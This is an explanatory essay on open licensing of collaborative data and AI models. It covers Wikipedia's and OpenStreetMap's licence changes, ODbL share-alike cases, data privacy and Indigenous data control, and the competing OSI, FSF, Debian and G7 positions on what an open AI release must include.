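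In December 2007 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the FSF for help (Creative Commons, *Wikipedia/CC news*, 2008). On 3 November 2008 the FSF published version 1.3 of the GFDL, which allowed public wikis to republish their GFDL material under CC BY-SA 3.0 (Lee, *FSF Releases New Version of GNU Free Documentation License*, 2008).

The new permission covered articles written years earlier. *GFDL 1.3* (2008), from Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, explains that this was possible because Wikipedia's licence notice let people reuse its text under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or any later version". Every contributor had, in effect, agreed in advance to the terms of any later version the FSF published.

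The FSF limited the permission tightly. According to the GNU Project, a work first published elsewhere qualified only if someone had added it to a wiki before 1 November 2008. This cutoff fell two days before the release, so nobody could read the new version and then upload another author's manual to a wiki to change its licence. Works with "Invariant Sections", which the GFDL lets authors protect from any change, did not qualify either. The permission expired on 1 August 2009.

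The Wikimedia Foundation then asked its editors. Anyone who had made at least 25 edits to a Wikimedia project before 15 March 2009 could vote between 12 April and 3 May. Phoebe (2009), in *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed*, reports 17,462 valid votes:

- 13,242 in favour (75.8%)
- 1,829 against (10.5%)
- 2,391 with no opinion (13.7%)

The board unanimously approved the proposal within a day of the vote result, and the change took effect on 15 June. If support had fallen below half, the proposal would have gone back to the community for discussion. Wikipedia kept the GFDL as a second licence where it could, but it can't offer text under the GFDL if editors import that text under CC BY-SA alone.

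No text was lost. The 1,829 opponents could not withdraw their articles, and people who had stopped editing years before had their work relicensed whether or not they heard about the vote. The Foundation did not legally need the vote, because the FSF's new version of the license had already given it the power to switch. But the vote showed that active editors supported the change, and the Foundation had good reason to check this because it depends on their unpaid work.

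### How OpenStreetMap changed its licence

OpenStreetMap originally published its data under CC BY-SA 2.0, a licence designed for creative works that relied on copyright and gave little protection to facts. At the time, even Creative Commons advised against using its licences for databases, except for CC0, which gives up all rights as far as the law allows. The OpenStreetMap Foundation explains that the old licence also required someone who made a map to share the finished map but not the improved data behind it, which other mappers could have used.

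Open Data Commons wrote a replacement, the Open Database License (ODbL), with OpenStreetMap's help and released it in June 2009. The ODbL combines a copyright licence, a licence of the EU database right and a contract, so it has some force even where facts have no other protection. In December 2009 the OpenStreetMap Foundation asked its 270 members whether to begin the licence change. The Foundation's *About The OpenStreetMap Licence Change* reports that 132 voted in favour, 16 voted against and 122 did not vote.

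But those members could not relicense other people's data. Later versions of CC BY-SA would not have helped, because the ODbL is a different licence from a different publisher. The Foundation had to ask each contributor, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan* records how it went about it:

- From 12 May 2010, new contributors had to accept terms that allowed both licences.
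- From 10 August 2010, existing contributors could accept voluntarily. The page offered no button for refusing.
- From 17 April 2011, they had to accept or decline before they could log in. Volunteers emailed people who had not answered and contacted those who had declined.
- From 19 June 2011, people who had not accepted could no longer edit.
- In July 2012, a program went through the whole map and removed what the project could not relicense.

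The voluntary phase went slowly. *Growing agreement to CT & relicensing OSM Data* (2010) recorded about 57 acceptances a day that December. About two months earlier, the project could have relicensed only 55% of the map's points and 47% of its lines, such as roads. Most of the remaining data became eligible after the project required people to answer before they could edit and contacted them through emails and personal appeals.

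According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Changes in the API*, the removal program altered or deleted each object that a non-accepting contributor had touched, so that the current version complied with the new licence. It kept the old data in the database with a special mark. OpenStreetMap's *Automated redactions complete* (2012) announced that more than 99% of the data had survived, with the heaviest losses in Poland and Australia.

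Mappers who commented on the announcement thought the percentage made the result look better than it was. One pointed out that a main road may have only two points while a footpath has 200, so a count of points is a poor measure of whether the map still works. In that mapper's area, whole villages had disappeared and motorways had broken into unconnected pieces. The mapper suspected that most of the lost data came from early volunteers who had drawn the important roads first and then left without hearing about the change. Another reported large blank areas in Cairo, where only a few people were available to fill them.

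A third asked why the program had emptied much of Adelaide, when the man who mapped it had put his work in the public domain. Someone replied that he had declared this on the project's wiki, but that nobody had accepted the new terms through the map account of the same name. Volunteers could not copy the missing roads back from the old map. They had to survey them again or trace them from aerial photographs and other permitted sources. Some people evidently cheated by shifting deleted points a small fixed distance, and other mappers complained that the project was slow to deal with it.

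On 5 September 2012 the board approved the switch in a 15-minute meeting. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *20120905 Board Meeting Agenda/Minutes* (2012) shows that four of the seven directors attended and that the other three had agreed beforehand. The change took effect a week later, more than five months after the original target.

Unlike Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap treated silence as refusal, mainly because the two projects' original licences left them in different legal positions. OpenStreetMap respected its dissenters, which took almost three years' work and meant losing parts of its map. To avoid repeating this process, it introduced contributor terms that let the OpenStreetMap Foundation adopt another free and open licence if the Foundation's members vote for it and active contributors approve. The Foundation's *License Proposal* defined active contributors as people who had edited in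 three of the past six months and who answered an email within three weeks.

Someone starting a shared database should put a rule for changing the licence in the contributor terms before accepting the first entry. An "or any later version" clause is simpler, but it lets whoever publishes the licence decide the new terms.

### A restaurant map under the Open Database License

Suppose a publisher in Ghent downloads OpenStreetMap's data and prints a walking map. Under the ODbL, the printed map is a "Produced Work", which is something made from a database but not itself a database. The publisher may sell the map and forbid others to copy its design. It must print a notice that the data comes from OpenStreetMap and is available under the ODbL, but it doesn't have to share any data because it hasn't changed any.

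Before the second edition, an employee corrects 30 footpaths in the downloaded data. The corrected version is a "Derivative Database", which the publisher can use internally without sharing anything. Once it sells maps made from the corrected data, it must license that data under the ODbL. It must also offer buyers either the whole corrected database or a file of the changes, and it can't charge for either if it supplies them online.

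The publisher also owns a list of 400 restaurants, which took its staff two years to compile. Whether it can keep the list to itself depends on how it combines the list with the map:

- It deletes all of OpenStreetMap's restaurants and plots only its own. The list stays private.
- It keeps OpenStreetMap's restaurants and links its own phone numbers to them. The phone numbers stay private, provided that all the restaurant phone numbers for the region are its own.
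- It merges the two lists, removes the duplicates and prints the result. It should expect to have to share the merged list, including its own 400 entries, under the ODbL.

The first outcome follows from the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Horizontal Map Layers* (2014) and the other two from its *Collective Database Guideline* (2016). The 2016 guideline says only that the firm's own data "may be subject" to share-alike if it is merged with OpenStreetMap data. The licence supports the stricter reading, that share-alike applies, because a new database that includes a substantial part of OpenStreetMap's contents is a Derivative Database.

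The share-alike duty begins when the publisher makes public the merged list or a map drawn from it, not when it merges the lists. If the publisher selected the 400 restaurants to fill gaps in OpenStreetMap, it must share them even if it puts them on a separate layer, because under the 2014 guideline the two layers work together as one set of restaurants.

Unlike the GPL, the ODbL requires sharing a changed database whenever a work made from it is used publicly. Under that wording, a website that shows visitors restaurants from a list merged with ODbL data must also offer them the list. In this respect the ODbL is closer to the Affero GPL.

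Williams Mullen's *OpenStreetMap Publishes Collective Database Guidelines (Examples Included)*, a note by an American law firm, reports that uncertainty over such terms had made many organizations reluctant to use the data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but in practice they offer a good deal of reassurance. Contributors have authorized the Foundation to publish the data as a single licensor, and the Foundation would find it hard to sue someone for following its own examples.

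The Open Database License (ODbL) is harder to enforce outside Europe. In the United States, it depends largely on contract law, and it is doubtful whether a contract binds someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to its terms.

### When sources pile up

A programmer may add a handful of libraries to a project, but someone making a flood map may need data from 60 towns, each requiring a credit in its own wording. Anyone who combines ten such maps could have 600 credits to display, perhaps on a phone. The Open Definition allows a licence to require attribution as long as the terms are "not onerous", but terms that are reasonable for each town's data can become a burden when combined.

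OpenStreetMap credits its sources on a web page and asks users to name only OpenStreetMap. Even this single credit has proved hard to maintain, and contributors have complained for years that commercial map services hide it by default.

A project can avoid the problem by releasing its data under CC0, as the Wikimedia Foundation does with Wikidata, its database of facts. The project can still ask for credit as a courtesy, but it gives up share-alike, so a company may take the data, improve it and keep the improvements to itself. That is a small loss for a list of bus stops that many people will want to combine with other data. A project with a large map that a competitor could take over has more reason to keep share-alike, for much the same reasons as a project with a large program.

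Share-alike licences can be incompatible with each other, a problem Wikipedia also had in 2009. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap both used versions of CC BY-SA for three years, until OpenStreetMap switched to the ODbL. A travel publisher can still print a Wikipedia article next to an OpenStreetMap map, because the map is a Produced Work. But it can't merge substantial amounts of OpenStreetMap data into a database that must stay under CC BY-SA. The ODbL lets Open Data Commons or another authorized body declare other licences compatible, but according to a comment on the licence made with the web annotation tool Hypothesis, Open Data Commons has declared none.

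The 2014 announcement *Open Definition 2.0* warned that the growing number of incompatible "open" licences was fragmenting open data, and promised that the definition would prevent this. But the definition only recommends that a licence "should be compatible with other open licenses", and both CC BY-SA and the ODbL meet it despite being incompatible with each other. Anyone combining sources therefore has to check that each pair of licences is compatible, preferably before collecting the data.

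### People and communities in the data

A licence can grant only rights that the licensor holds. The ODbL explicitly excludes privacy and data protection rights in a database's contents. If a clinic published its patient records under the ODbL, a company that downloaded them in the EU would still need a lawful basis to process them.

The freedoms themselves increase the risk to the patients. A licence that permits use of the data for any purpose would not prohibit an insurer from matching records to names. The Open Definition also requires permission to be irrevocable, but European law often entitles people to have their data erased. The clinic could delete its own copy but could not recall copies it had already shared.

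Under the Definition of Free Cultural Works, a work is not free if privacy rights prevent people from exercising the freedoms. A clinic therefore can't advertise its patient records as free, but the definition doesn't help anyone decide what to release. The usual compromise is to publish totals and let approved researchers see individual records under supervision. These researchers do not have the four freedoms, and the clinic should say so rather than call the records open.

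Development agencies have reached a similar position on AI. They use the term "digital public goods" for open software, data and content with certain safeguards. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), officials of the Asian Development Bank insist on "privacy by design" and warn that requiring components such as training data to be fully open could invite misuse.

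Privacy law mostly protects individuals, but data can also harm a group. A map of medicinal plants could lead collectors to a place that a community has looked after for centuries, even if the map names nobody. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to deal with such cases. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it, and people who work with the data should answer to them for its effects.

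The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR barely addresses who gains from reuse. FAIR does not require data to be open, so a project can follow both sets of principles.

CARE is much harder to reconcile with the four freedoms. A community with authority to control its data can allow a health study and refuse a mining company, but the Open Definition forbids this kind of discrimination between users and purposes. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings for speech recognition in the Māori language. It wrote its own licence for them, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of releasing them openly, so that control and benefits would stay with Māori.

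Supporters of open data have serious objections to community control of data. Someone has to decide who speaks for a community, and its members may disagree. Leaders could also use their authority to suppress facts that embarrass them, such as pollution from a mine they approved. These objections are strongest for data about the conduct of people in power and much weaker for data about a burial site or a recording of somebody's grandmother, where outsiders benefit most from openness and the community bears most of the risk.

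A project can combine the two approaches by keeping such data in a separate database. For example, a community can plot its burial sites over OpenStreetMap's roads and rivers and show the result to whomever it chooses. The ODbL does not require the community to share its data on the sites if it compiled the data independently and did not mix it with OpenStreetMap's own burial sites. The community should not add the sites to OpenStreetMap itself, because anyone may copy the data there and use it for any purpose.

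## Deciding what must be released with an AI model

The free software definition and the GPL both assume that a program has a preferred form for modification, its source code. A programmer starts from the source code whether correcting a spelling mistake in a menu or rewriting half the program. With an AI model, the starting point depends on the change. A company that wants a chatbot to sound like its own help desk fine-tunes the weights, while a developer who wants to leave pirated books out of the next version goes back to the training data and trains again.

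Definitions of free or open AI differ on what a developer must release. Some require only the weights, under a free licence. Others also require the training code and a description of the data, and the strictest require the data itself. The choice determines which faults outsiders can find and repair without the developer's help.

### The case for weights alone

People who adapt a model often never look at its training data. They download the weights, collect a few thousand examples of the behaviour they want and fine-tune the model on them, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. If the preferred form for modifying a model is whatever people choose to work on, then for these users it is the weights. Even the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which defends a stricter rule, accepts that researchers do not necessarily use the training data when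 they modify a trained model.

FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* reproduces the Open Weight Definition, which adapts the Open Source Definition to open-weight releases. Developers must supply the weights in the form a practitioner would use. Scrambled weights do not qualify, nor do checkpoints saved partway through training. None of the ten criteria requires training code or data.

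In a discussion among developers of the Emacs text editor, someone asked whether models are "just data" or more like object code, the executable form of a program. Stallman (2023) replied that this was not the crucial question. He argued that models should carry a free licence because they help control how a system behaves. In every example he had heard of, the company either kept the model on its own server or released it under a licence that restricted freedom 0. Some developers have since released weights under free licences, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the MIT License for its R1 model. Stallman's answer does not settle whether users need anything besides freely licensed weights.

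In 2026 inno3, a French consultancy that advises on open licensing, proposed treating model weights like object code. The comparison suggests that releasing the weights alone is not enough, since users of a program need the source code as well as the executable. But the comparison understates how much people can change a model by fine-tuning it.

Fine-tuning is much less help to someone who wants to know why a model goes wrong. Jackson (2018), a Debian developer, wrote that users who dislike a neural network's results cannot sensibly diagnose and fix the problem by editing its tables of weights. He added that without the training data and software, they cannot retrain it even if they are willing to rent the hardware. His first claim is now too strong, because fine-tuning lets users correct many faults without understanding them, but his second still holds.

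### The Open Source Initiative's three components

The OSI adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone may use, study, modify and share an open source AI system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer of a machine-learning system must release three components.

| Component | What it must contain | Legal terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
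| Data information | Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" | Terms approved by the OSI |
| Code | The complete source code used to train and run the system, including code for processing and filtering data, training settings, testing and the model's architecture | Licences approved by the OSI |
| Parameters | The weights and other configuration settings | Terms approved by the OSI |

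The definition uses the word "terms" for parameters because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to license, but the OSI still wants an explicit assurance that everyone may use the parameters. InfoQ (2024) lists intermediate training states among the parameters, though the definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what a release might include.

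Requiring training code goes beyond the Open Source Definition, which allows ordinary software to depend on a proprietary compiler. The OSI's reason is that programmers can usually replace one compiler with another that follows the same standard. No such standard exists for training code, so if a developer withholds it, others can only guess how the model was trained from the data.

The OSI divides training data into four classes, all of which a developer may use:

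| Class of data | Meaning | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Others can inspect it for as long as it remains available | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable nonpublic | The developer cannot share it for reasons it can explain, such as personal information | Describe in detail what it is, how the developer collected it and what its characteristics are |

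These duties come from the OSI's answers to questions, and the first is stricter than the definition. The definition requires developers to provide sufficiently detailed information about their training data, but not to make the data available (BigDATAwire, 2024). A developer who trained on an open collection of books could argue that a list of the books is enough, but under the OSI's answers they would have to publish the collection. Anyone who writes the definition into a contract or a funding rule should add that duty explicitly.

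The answers are also inconsistent about the preferred form for modification. In one place they include "all legally shareable data used in the training process". In another, the OSI says that outsiders can build their own version of a model from the same information the developers had. That is true if all the data is open, but if some of it can't be shared, outsiders have only a description of records the developers had.

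### How the OSI left out the data

According to its final report, the Open Source Initiative first planned to finish its definition of open source AI in 2025. The partners it consulted feared that by then the term would have become meaningless, or European regulators would have written their own definition. The board moved the deadline up to October 2024 and insisted that some existing AI systems must qualify.

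In early 2024, four groups of volunteers each studied one system (the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the image-processing library OpenCV) and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The combined votes put code, architecture and weights under "required" and training datasets only under "maybe required". The organizers admit that they drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" required arbitrarily. They wanted to test whether a definition that didn't require training data would include models that clearly were not open source, such as Llama.

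Volunteers reviewed 13 systems. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and the two models of the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, and BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed under different licences. However, most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documentation. The OSI concluded that it should continue to approve licences but not certify individual systems, so a developer that calls a model open source AI has usually made that judgement itself.

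The vote is some evidence of what practitioners find useful, but the groups were small and the result depended on the cutoff the organizers chose. The review showed that the definition sorted a few well-known models roughly as the OSI had hoped, but this does not establish that people can repair the models that passed.

The Free Software Foundation's newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), summarised a critique by Bradley M. Kuhn of the Conservancy. Kuhn accuses the OSI of rushing to suit the industry and says it made a fatal oversight by not requiring that others can reproduce a large language model. The OSI's account of its deadline partly supports the charge of haste. Its wish to have qualifying examples is easier to defend, because governments were about to write rules favouring open source AI and needed to know which systems those rules covered. But Stallman published his first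 definition of free software when the GNU system was far from finished, and the definition served as a goal.

### Data that nobody may republish

The strongest argument for data information is that a developer may have the right to train on data without having the right to pass it on. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who agree to let researchers use their records to develop a medical model but do not agree to have those records published. Similarly, European copyright law has an exception that allows developers to copy protected works to train a model, but it does not cover redistributing them.

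*Explaining the concept of Data information*, by a contributor to the OSI's forum, gives the example of a developer who trains on web pages whose owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of training. The developer can legally train on the pages but not republish them. It can still record which version of each page it used, when and how it fetched the page, and how it split the text into fragments for the model. Others can then fetch the same pages, as long as they stay online.

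Differences between national laws add to the difficulty. Work that is in the public domain in one country may be protected in another, and Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. Very large collections of text also contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not want a model to be disqualified because someone finds a single example. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was still a draft, also points out that developers who publish their data make themselves easy to sue, while companies that may have used the same material keep quiet and are much harder to catch.

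These points show that a strict rule would exclude many useful models, but not that users are free to study and change a model without its data. The OSI warns that requiring the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. That is a reason to want a broader label, but a hospital can't repair a faulty model any more easily when the developer withheld the training records because of the law rather than by choice.

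The niche has also grown. The OSI itself reported in 2025 that the research group EleutherAI had published the Common Pile, an openly licensed text collection, and that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US charity, was training its OLMo models entirely on open datasets. Publishing the data is not especially difficult for many smaller systems, such as one that recognizes leaf diseases.

### The case for requiring the data

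Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls the OSI's definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data. FOSS Force quotes him as arguing that the data is the source code, since "it's how the model gets programmed". Perens, who drafted most of the Open Source Definition, would apply that older definition to both the software and the training data. In FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), a year after the OSI's decision, he and Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, were still advising people to avoid the new definition.

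The OSI replies that nobody programs a model in the usual sense. People wrote the Linux kernel's source code line by line, and a computer can reliably compile it into the same executable again. A model acquires its abilities during training, often unpredictably, and even its creators may struggle to reproduce the result. This is a fair objection to calling the training data source code, but a weaker reason for withholding the data, because users who cannot predict a model's behaviour from its code have a greater need to see the data that shaped it.

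Access to the dataset also affects who can improve a model. A critic of the OSI argues in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, on the OSI's forum, that for many nonfree models most of the work goes into collecting and selecting data. Outsiders who cannot see the dataset have no natural way to contribute to that work. They can fine-tune the released model, but they cannot send the developer the equivalent of a bug fix.

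The FSF shares this view. It set up a working group and announced its preliminary conclusions in October 2024. For a machine-learning application to be free, its software must be free, and its training data and the related scripts must respect all users according to the four freedoms. (The FSF avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it doubts that these systems understand anything.)

Zoë Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, the Free Software Foundation's executive director and licensing manager, add that users must be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further (*Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, slides for a 2025 talk). According to the transcript of the talk (Free Software Foundation, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, 2025), they believed that further training cannot remove a bias that a model has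 already learned. They stressed that they were not experts in machine learning, and later listed whether this is true as a question they still had to answer. They were right to be careful, because further training can make biased answers much rarer, although it is hard to prove that the bias is gone and will not return when someone asks in a different way.

After the FSF's announcement, a defender of the OSI's position replied on the forum that the two organizations agreed on the main point, that training data is not source code in the usual sense. The same person thought the FSF had not unequivocally demanded free data. That reading is hard to defend after the 2025 talk, in which Kooyman said the FSF was moving towards full inclusion of training data and did not support the OSI's conclusion.

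### A nonfree model that may be worth using

In a statement quoted by FOSS Force, the FSF accepts that a developer may have "valid moral reasons" to withhold training data, for instance when it consists of patients' medical records. The FSF would still call such an application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it helps with a specialized job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease.

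This allowance applies only if all the software in the application is free and the developer distributes the whole application in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both. A diagnostic system that a hospital can use only by sending scans to a company's server does not qualify, even if its diagnoses are accurate.

The OSI and the FSF could therefore both accept a hospital's use of the same medical model, but the OSI would let its developer call it open source, while the FSF would insist on calling it "nonfree". Both bodies want a yes-or-no test, whereas the G7's tiers grade releases by how open they are. The FSF's label is more useful to a buyer, because the hospital learns from it that there is something it can't inspect. The speakers in 2025 also hoped that a strict standard would push developers to find ways to train good models without private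 records, which they have less reason to do if they can already call their models open source.

At the same talk, an audience member raised a harder example, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose training data nobody should publish. Kooyman replied that a nonfree system might sometimes be morally justifiable, but that the FSF was still considering the question. The speakers also considered reusing the term "free but trapped", which the movement once applied to free programs that could run only on Sun's proprietary version of Java. A model with free software and free weights might be similarly trapped by data that its developer cannot release.

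The FSF set no deadline, though Kooyman said the work would not take years. In April 2026, the FSF listed what users need to control their computing, in a post mainly about licences that restrict uses. The list, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, includes complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the source code. PulseAugur's *Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning*, a machine-written summary from mid-2026, reports that the working group has finished and that the FSF is drafting a formal definition. The summary draws on a single link from a discussion site, so it is weak evidence that the work is complete.

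The Software Freedom Conservancy has set out an ideal rather than a minimum. It convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) presents the committee's joint statement, *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom*. The Conservancy describes it as a vision of how such systems should work to respect users' software freedom as fully as possible. An ideal can be stricter than a definition because no existing product has to meet it, but for the same reason it is of little use to someone choosing a model now.

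### Debian's unfinished rule

Debian must eventually answer this question because its volunteers have to decide which files go into the system. Its main archive is supposed to contain only software that people can build from source using other software in that archive. In 2018 Jackson applied this rule to neural networks. *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications* (2018), written by a Debian developer who agreed with him, quotes his argument. Jackson reasoned that the source code of a trained network is its training data. He concluded that Debian probably may not distribute a GPL-licensed network at all without that data, because the GPL requires distributors to provide the preferred form for modification.

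The legal part of this argument is uncertain because it depends on copyright covering the weights and on a court accepting the data as their source. A developer who holds the rights in a model needs no licence to publish it, so the problem would arise only for others who pass it on.

After the 2018 debate, some developers wrote an unofficial machine-learning policy for Debian. One comment on the draft, *Explain why freedom matters here*, suggested that the policy explain why models matter, for readers who think of them as mere data. Its example was software that moderates comments on a website, where the model decides what happens to each comment and nobody can tell why by reading the model.

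In 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had also been in the OSI's Llama 2 group, proposed a general resolution, which all Debian developers can vote on. Under his proposal, a model released without its original training data or training program would not have met the Debian Free Software Guidelines, even if its weights had a free licence. According to Debian's page on the proposal, such a model might comply with the OSI's definition.

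Stefano Zacchiroli, a former Debian leader who had taken part in the same OSI group, asked how this would work in practice. A reader's comment on LWN, a Linux news site, quotes his questions. Should Debian put the training data in the model's source package or in a separate one? Should it set up special storage so that the volunteers who host copies of its archive do not run out of disk space? Or should it link to data on servers it does not control? Linking would save Debian storage space, but a link can break while Debian is still distributing the model.

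Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before it came to a vote, so it did not give Debian a project-wide rule. Many Debian developers think the data is required, but the project has never counted how many.

### A hospital with a faulty batch of records

A repair shows most clearly what each position means in practice. Suppose a hospital in Porto downloads a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its radiologists notice that the model often misses the disease on images from portable machines. They don't know that one clinic that supplied training data had labelled 3,000 portable scans as healthy when they showed pneumonia. The hospital wants to find the records causing the errors and remove their effect.

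| What the hospital has | Finding the fault | Removing its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights alone | It can test the model on its own scans and show that portable ones cause trouble, but not why | It can fine-tune on correctly labelled portable scans, then test again |
| Weights and code | It can spot an error in the processing, such as a line that turns "uncertain" into "healthy"; in this case the code is sound | It can train a new model by the same method, if it has enough scans of its own |
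| Weights, code and data information | It may learn that one clinic supplied most of the portable scans and labelled them differently | It can assemble similar data without that clinic's scans and train a new model |
| Weights, code and the data | It can open the clinic's scans, compare them with their labels and identify the 3,000 errors | It can correct or delete those records and retrain from scratch |

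Fine-tuning may well be all the hospital needs. If a new test on several thousand portable scans shows that the model now performs as well on them as on other images, patients are safer within weeks. But the hospital has not removed the faulty records' influence, and it may not have tested every situation where they matter. It also cannot tell other hospitals which records are wrong.

Data information helps more than its critics allow. A good description of the training data would lead the radiologists to the right clinic. The OSI also wants the description to be detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. But the developer writes the description. A developer who never noticed the wrong labels will report in good faith that the clinic's radiologists labelled the scans, and the hospital has no way to check.

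With the data, the hospital can retrain the model without the faulty records, but it has to pay for the training. Ai2 has published the weights, code and data of its Olmo 3 language models. In its 2025 report on them, it estimated that training the largest, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialized chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to roughly $2.75 million. Since two training runs rarely produce identical models, the hospital would want to train once with the faulty records and once without them, to be sure that any difference came from the records. For a model of this size, the two runs would cost roughly $5.5 million.

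A model that analyzes X-rays is usually far smaller than Olmo 3, and a research group can often train one in a few days on equipment it already has. Even with a large model, anyone who has a checkpoint saved before training used the faulty records could restart from it and repeat only the rest of the training. This is a good reason to publish checkpoints together with the order of the training data.

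The four freedoms don't depend on what each user can afford, because people can exercise them together. Some people doubt that the data for the largest models is worth demanding, since retraining them will remain too expensive for nearly everyone. However, forty hospitals could share the cost of retraining a model, or one university could do it for all of them, but only if they have the data. Searching the records for errors also costs far less than retraining, and a hospital that finds the 3,000 bad labels can publish the list and press the developer to act.

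If the records are private, the developer could still let approved researchers inspect them under supervision, and it could run searches on request and promise to retrain the model when somebody proves an error. The hospital would then depend on the developer, which is what free software is meant to prevent, so the hospital should get these commitments in its contract.

### Whose freedoms count

Luis Villa, a lawyer who led the revision of Mozilla's open source licence, has asked whose freedoms count when people define open AI. The answer was fairly simple for ordinary software, because the person who ran a program was usually the one it affected. The patient in Porto does not run the pneumonia model and may never hear of it, but she bears the consequences if it misses her illness.

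The OSI's list of stakeholders includes "subjects", people affected by a system they don't intentionally use, and gives people refused a loan as an example. But the freedoms in the OSI's definition belong to those who receive the system. A patient would benefit from them only if her hospital, a regulator or a researcher used them on her behalf.

Subjects also have conflicting interests. A patient whose scan the model reads wants somebody to be able to trace errors back to the training records, but a patient whose scan is among those records may want nobody outside the clinic to see it. No release rule can fully satisfy both, but the FSF's solution of using such a model while calling it nonfree at least makes the conflict visible. If a model is trained on public web pages to write advertising copy, there is much less reason to withhold anything that can legally be released.

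Anyone setting up a system that includes a model should therefore decide what must be released based on what the system's users and subjects may need to repair. If users only want to adapt the model's tone or vocabulary, free weights and the code to run and fine-tune them are enough. If the model makes decisions about people, someone independent of the developer needs access to the data, even if the public cannot have it.

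### The OSI's review

The OSI treated version 1.0 as a starting point. According to the Joomla Community Magazine, the OSI planned to spend 2025 collecting problems through a working group and to update the definition by the last quarter of 2026. *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at the All Things Open conference that October, covered recommendations to the OSI's board for an updated version.

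The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was still consulting on the definition in autumn 2026. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced small meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and in Barcelona on 27 October, where people from companies, universities, governments and open source projects were to discuss the definition's effects and future. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may help a company lawyer speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see whose arguments prevailed. In the first round of consultation, by contrast, the OSI published its volunteers' votes with their initials.

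The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), posted on 10 November, presents the Raleigh meeting as the first in a series about the future of the Open Source AI Definition. On 1 December, the initiative's website still listed version 1.0 as the definition. A funder or public body that requires "open source AI" should name that version and state separately whether it wants the training data, since a later version may have different requirements for that data.

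## Grading an AI release by how open it is

Suppose one developer publishes a model with everything except the code that filtered its training data, and another publishes only the weights and forbids commercial use. Neither release meets the OSI's definition, so the definition can't help a hospital choose between them. The G7 (2026), a group of seven large industrial democracies, has proposed a scale instead. Its digital ministers approved the *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026. The text isn't binding, but the ministers ask people who call an AI "open" to state at least which parts are available and whether restrictions apply to them.

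### The G7's four tiers

The Vision grades openness on five components: weights, deployment code (the code needed to run the model), training code, training data and use restrictions. Use restrictions are licence terms that limit use of the model, for instance to non-commercial work or certain countries. The table lists the tiers from most to least open.

| Tier | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
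| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required | All of it |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required | All that the developer can share, with a description of the rest |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Required | Not required | Not required |

The release must be free of charge in every tier. The Vision defines an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions". The definition refers to the licence lists of the OSI and the GNU Project, which both include the GPL, although "without restrictions" would exclude copyleft licences if read literally.

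A release's licence can affect its grade more than what the release contains. If a university publishes a model's weights, code and every training record, but only for non-commercial research, the model is in the lowest tier, below one for which a company releases only the weights and a short loading script under the MIT License. Some releases fit no tier, such as weights that a developer uploads without a licence.

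The second tier resembles the OSI's definition because the OSI helped draft the Vision over three months (Open Source Initiative, 2026). The OSI describes two differences. One is that the Vision lets a developer withhold training data only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible". A company that keeps a shareable dataset secret to stay ahead of its rivals could satisfy the OSI's definition by describing the dataset thoroughly. Under the Vision, its release would drop to Open Weights, even if the company published all its training code.

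The Vision is more lenient about documentation, requiring a description of only the missing data, while the OSI requires one of all the data. Someone who downloads several terabytes of published text may want to know how the developer collected it, but the Vision doesn't require the developer to say.

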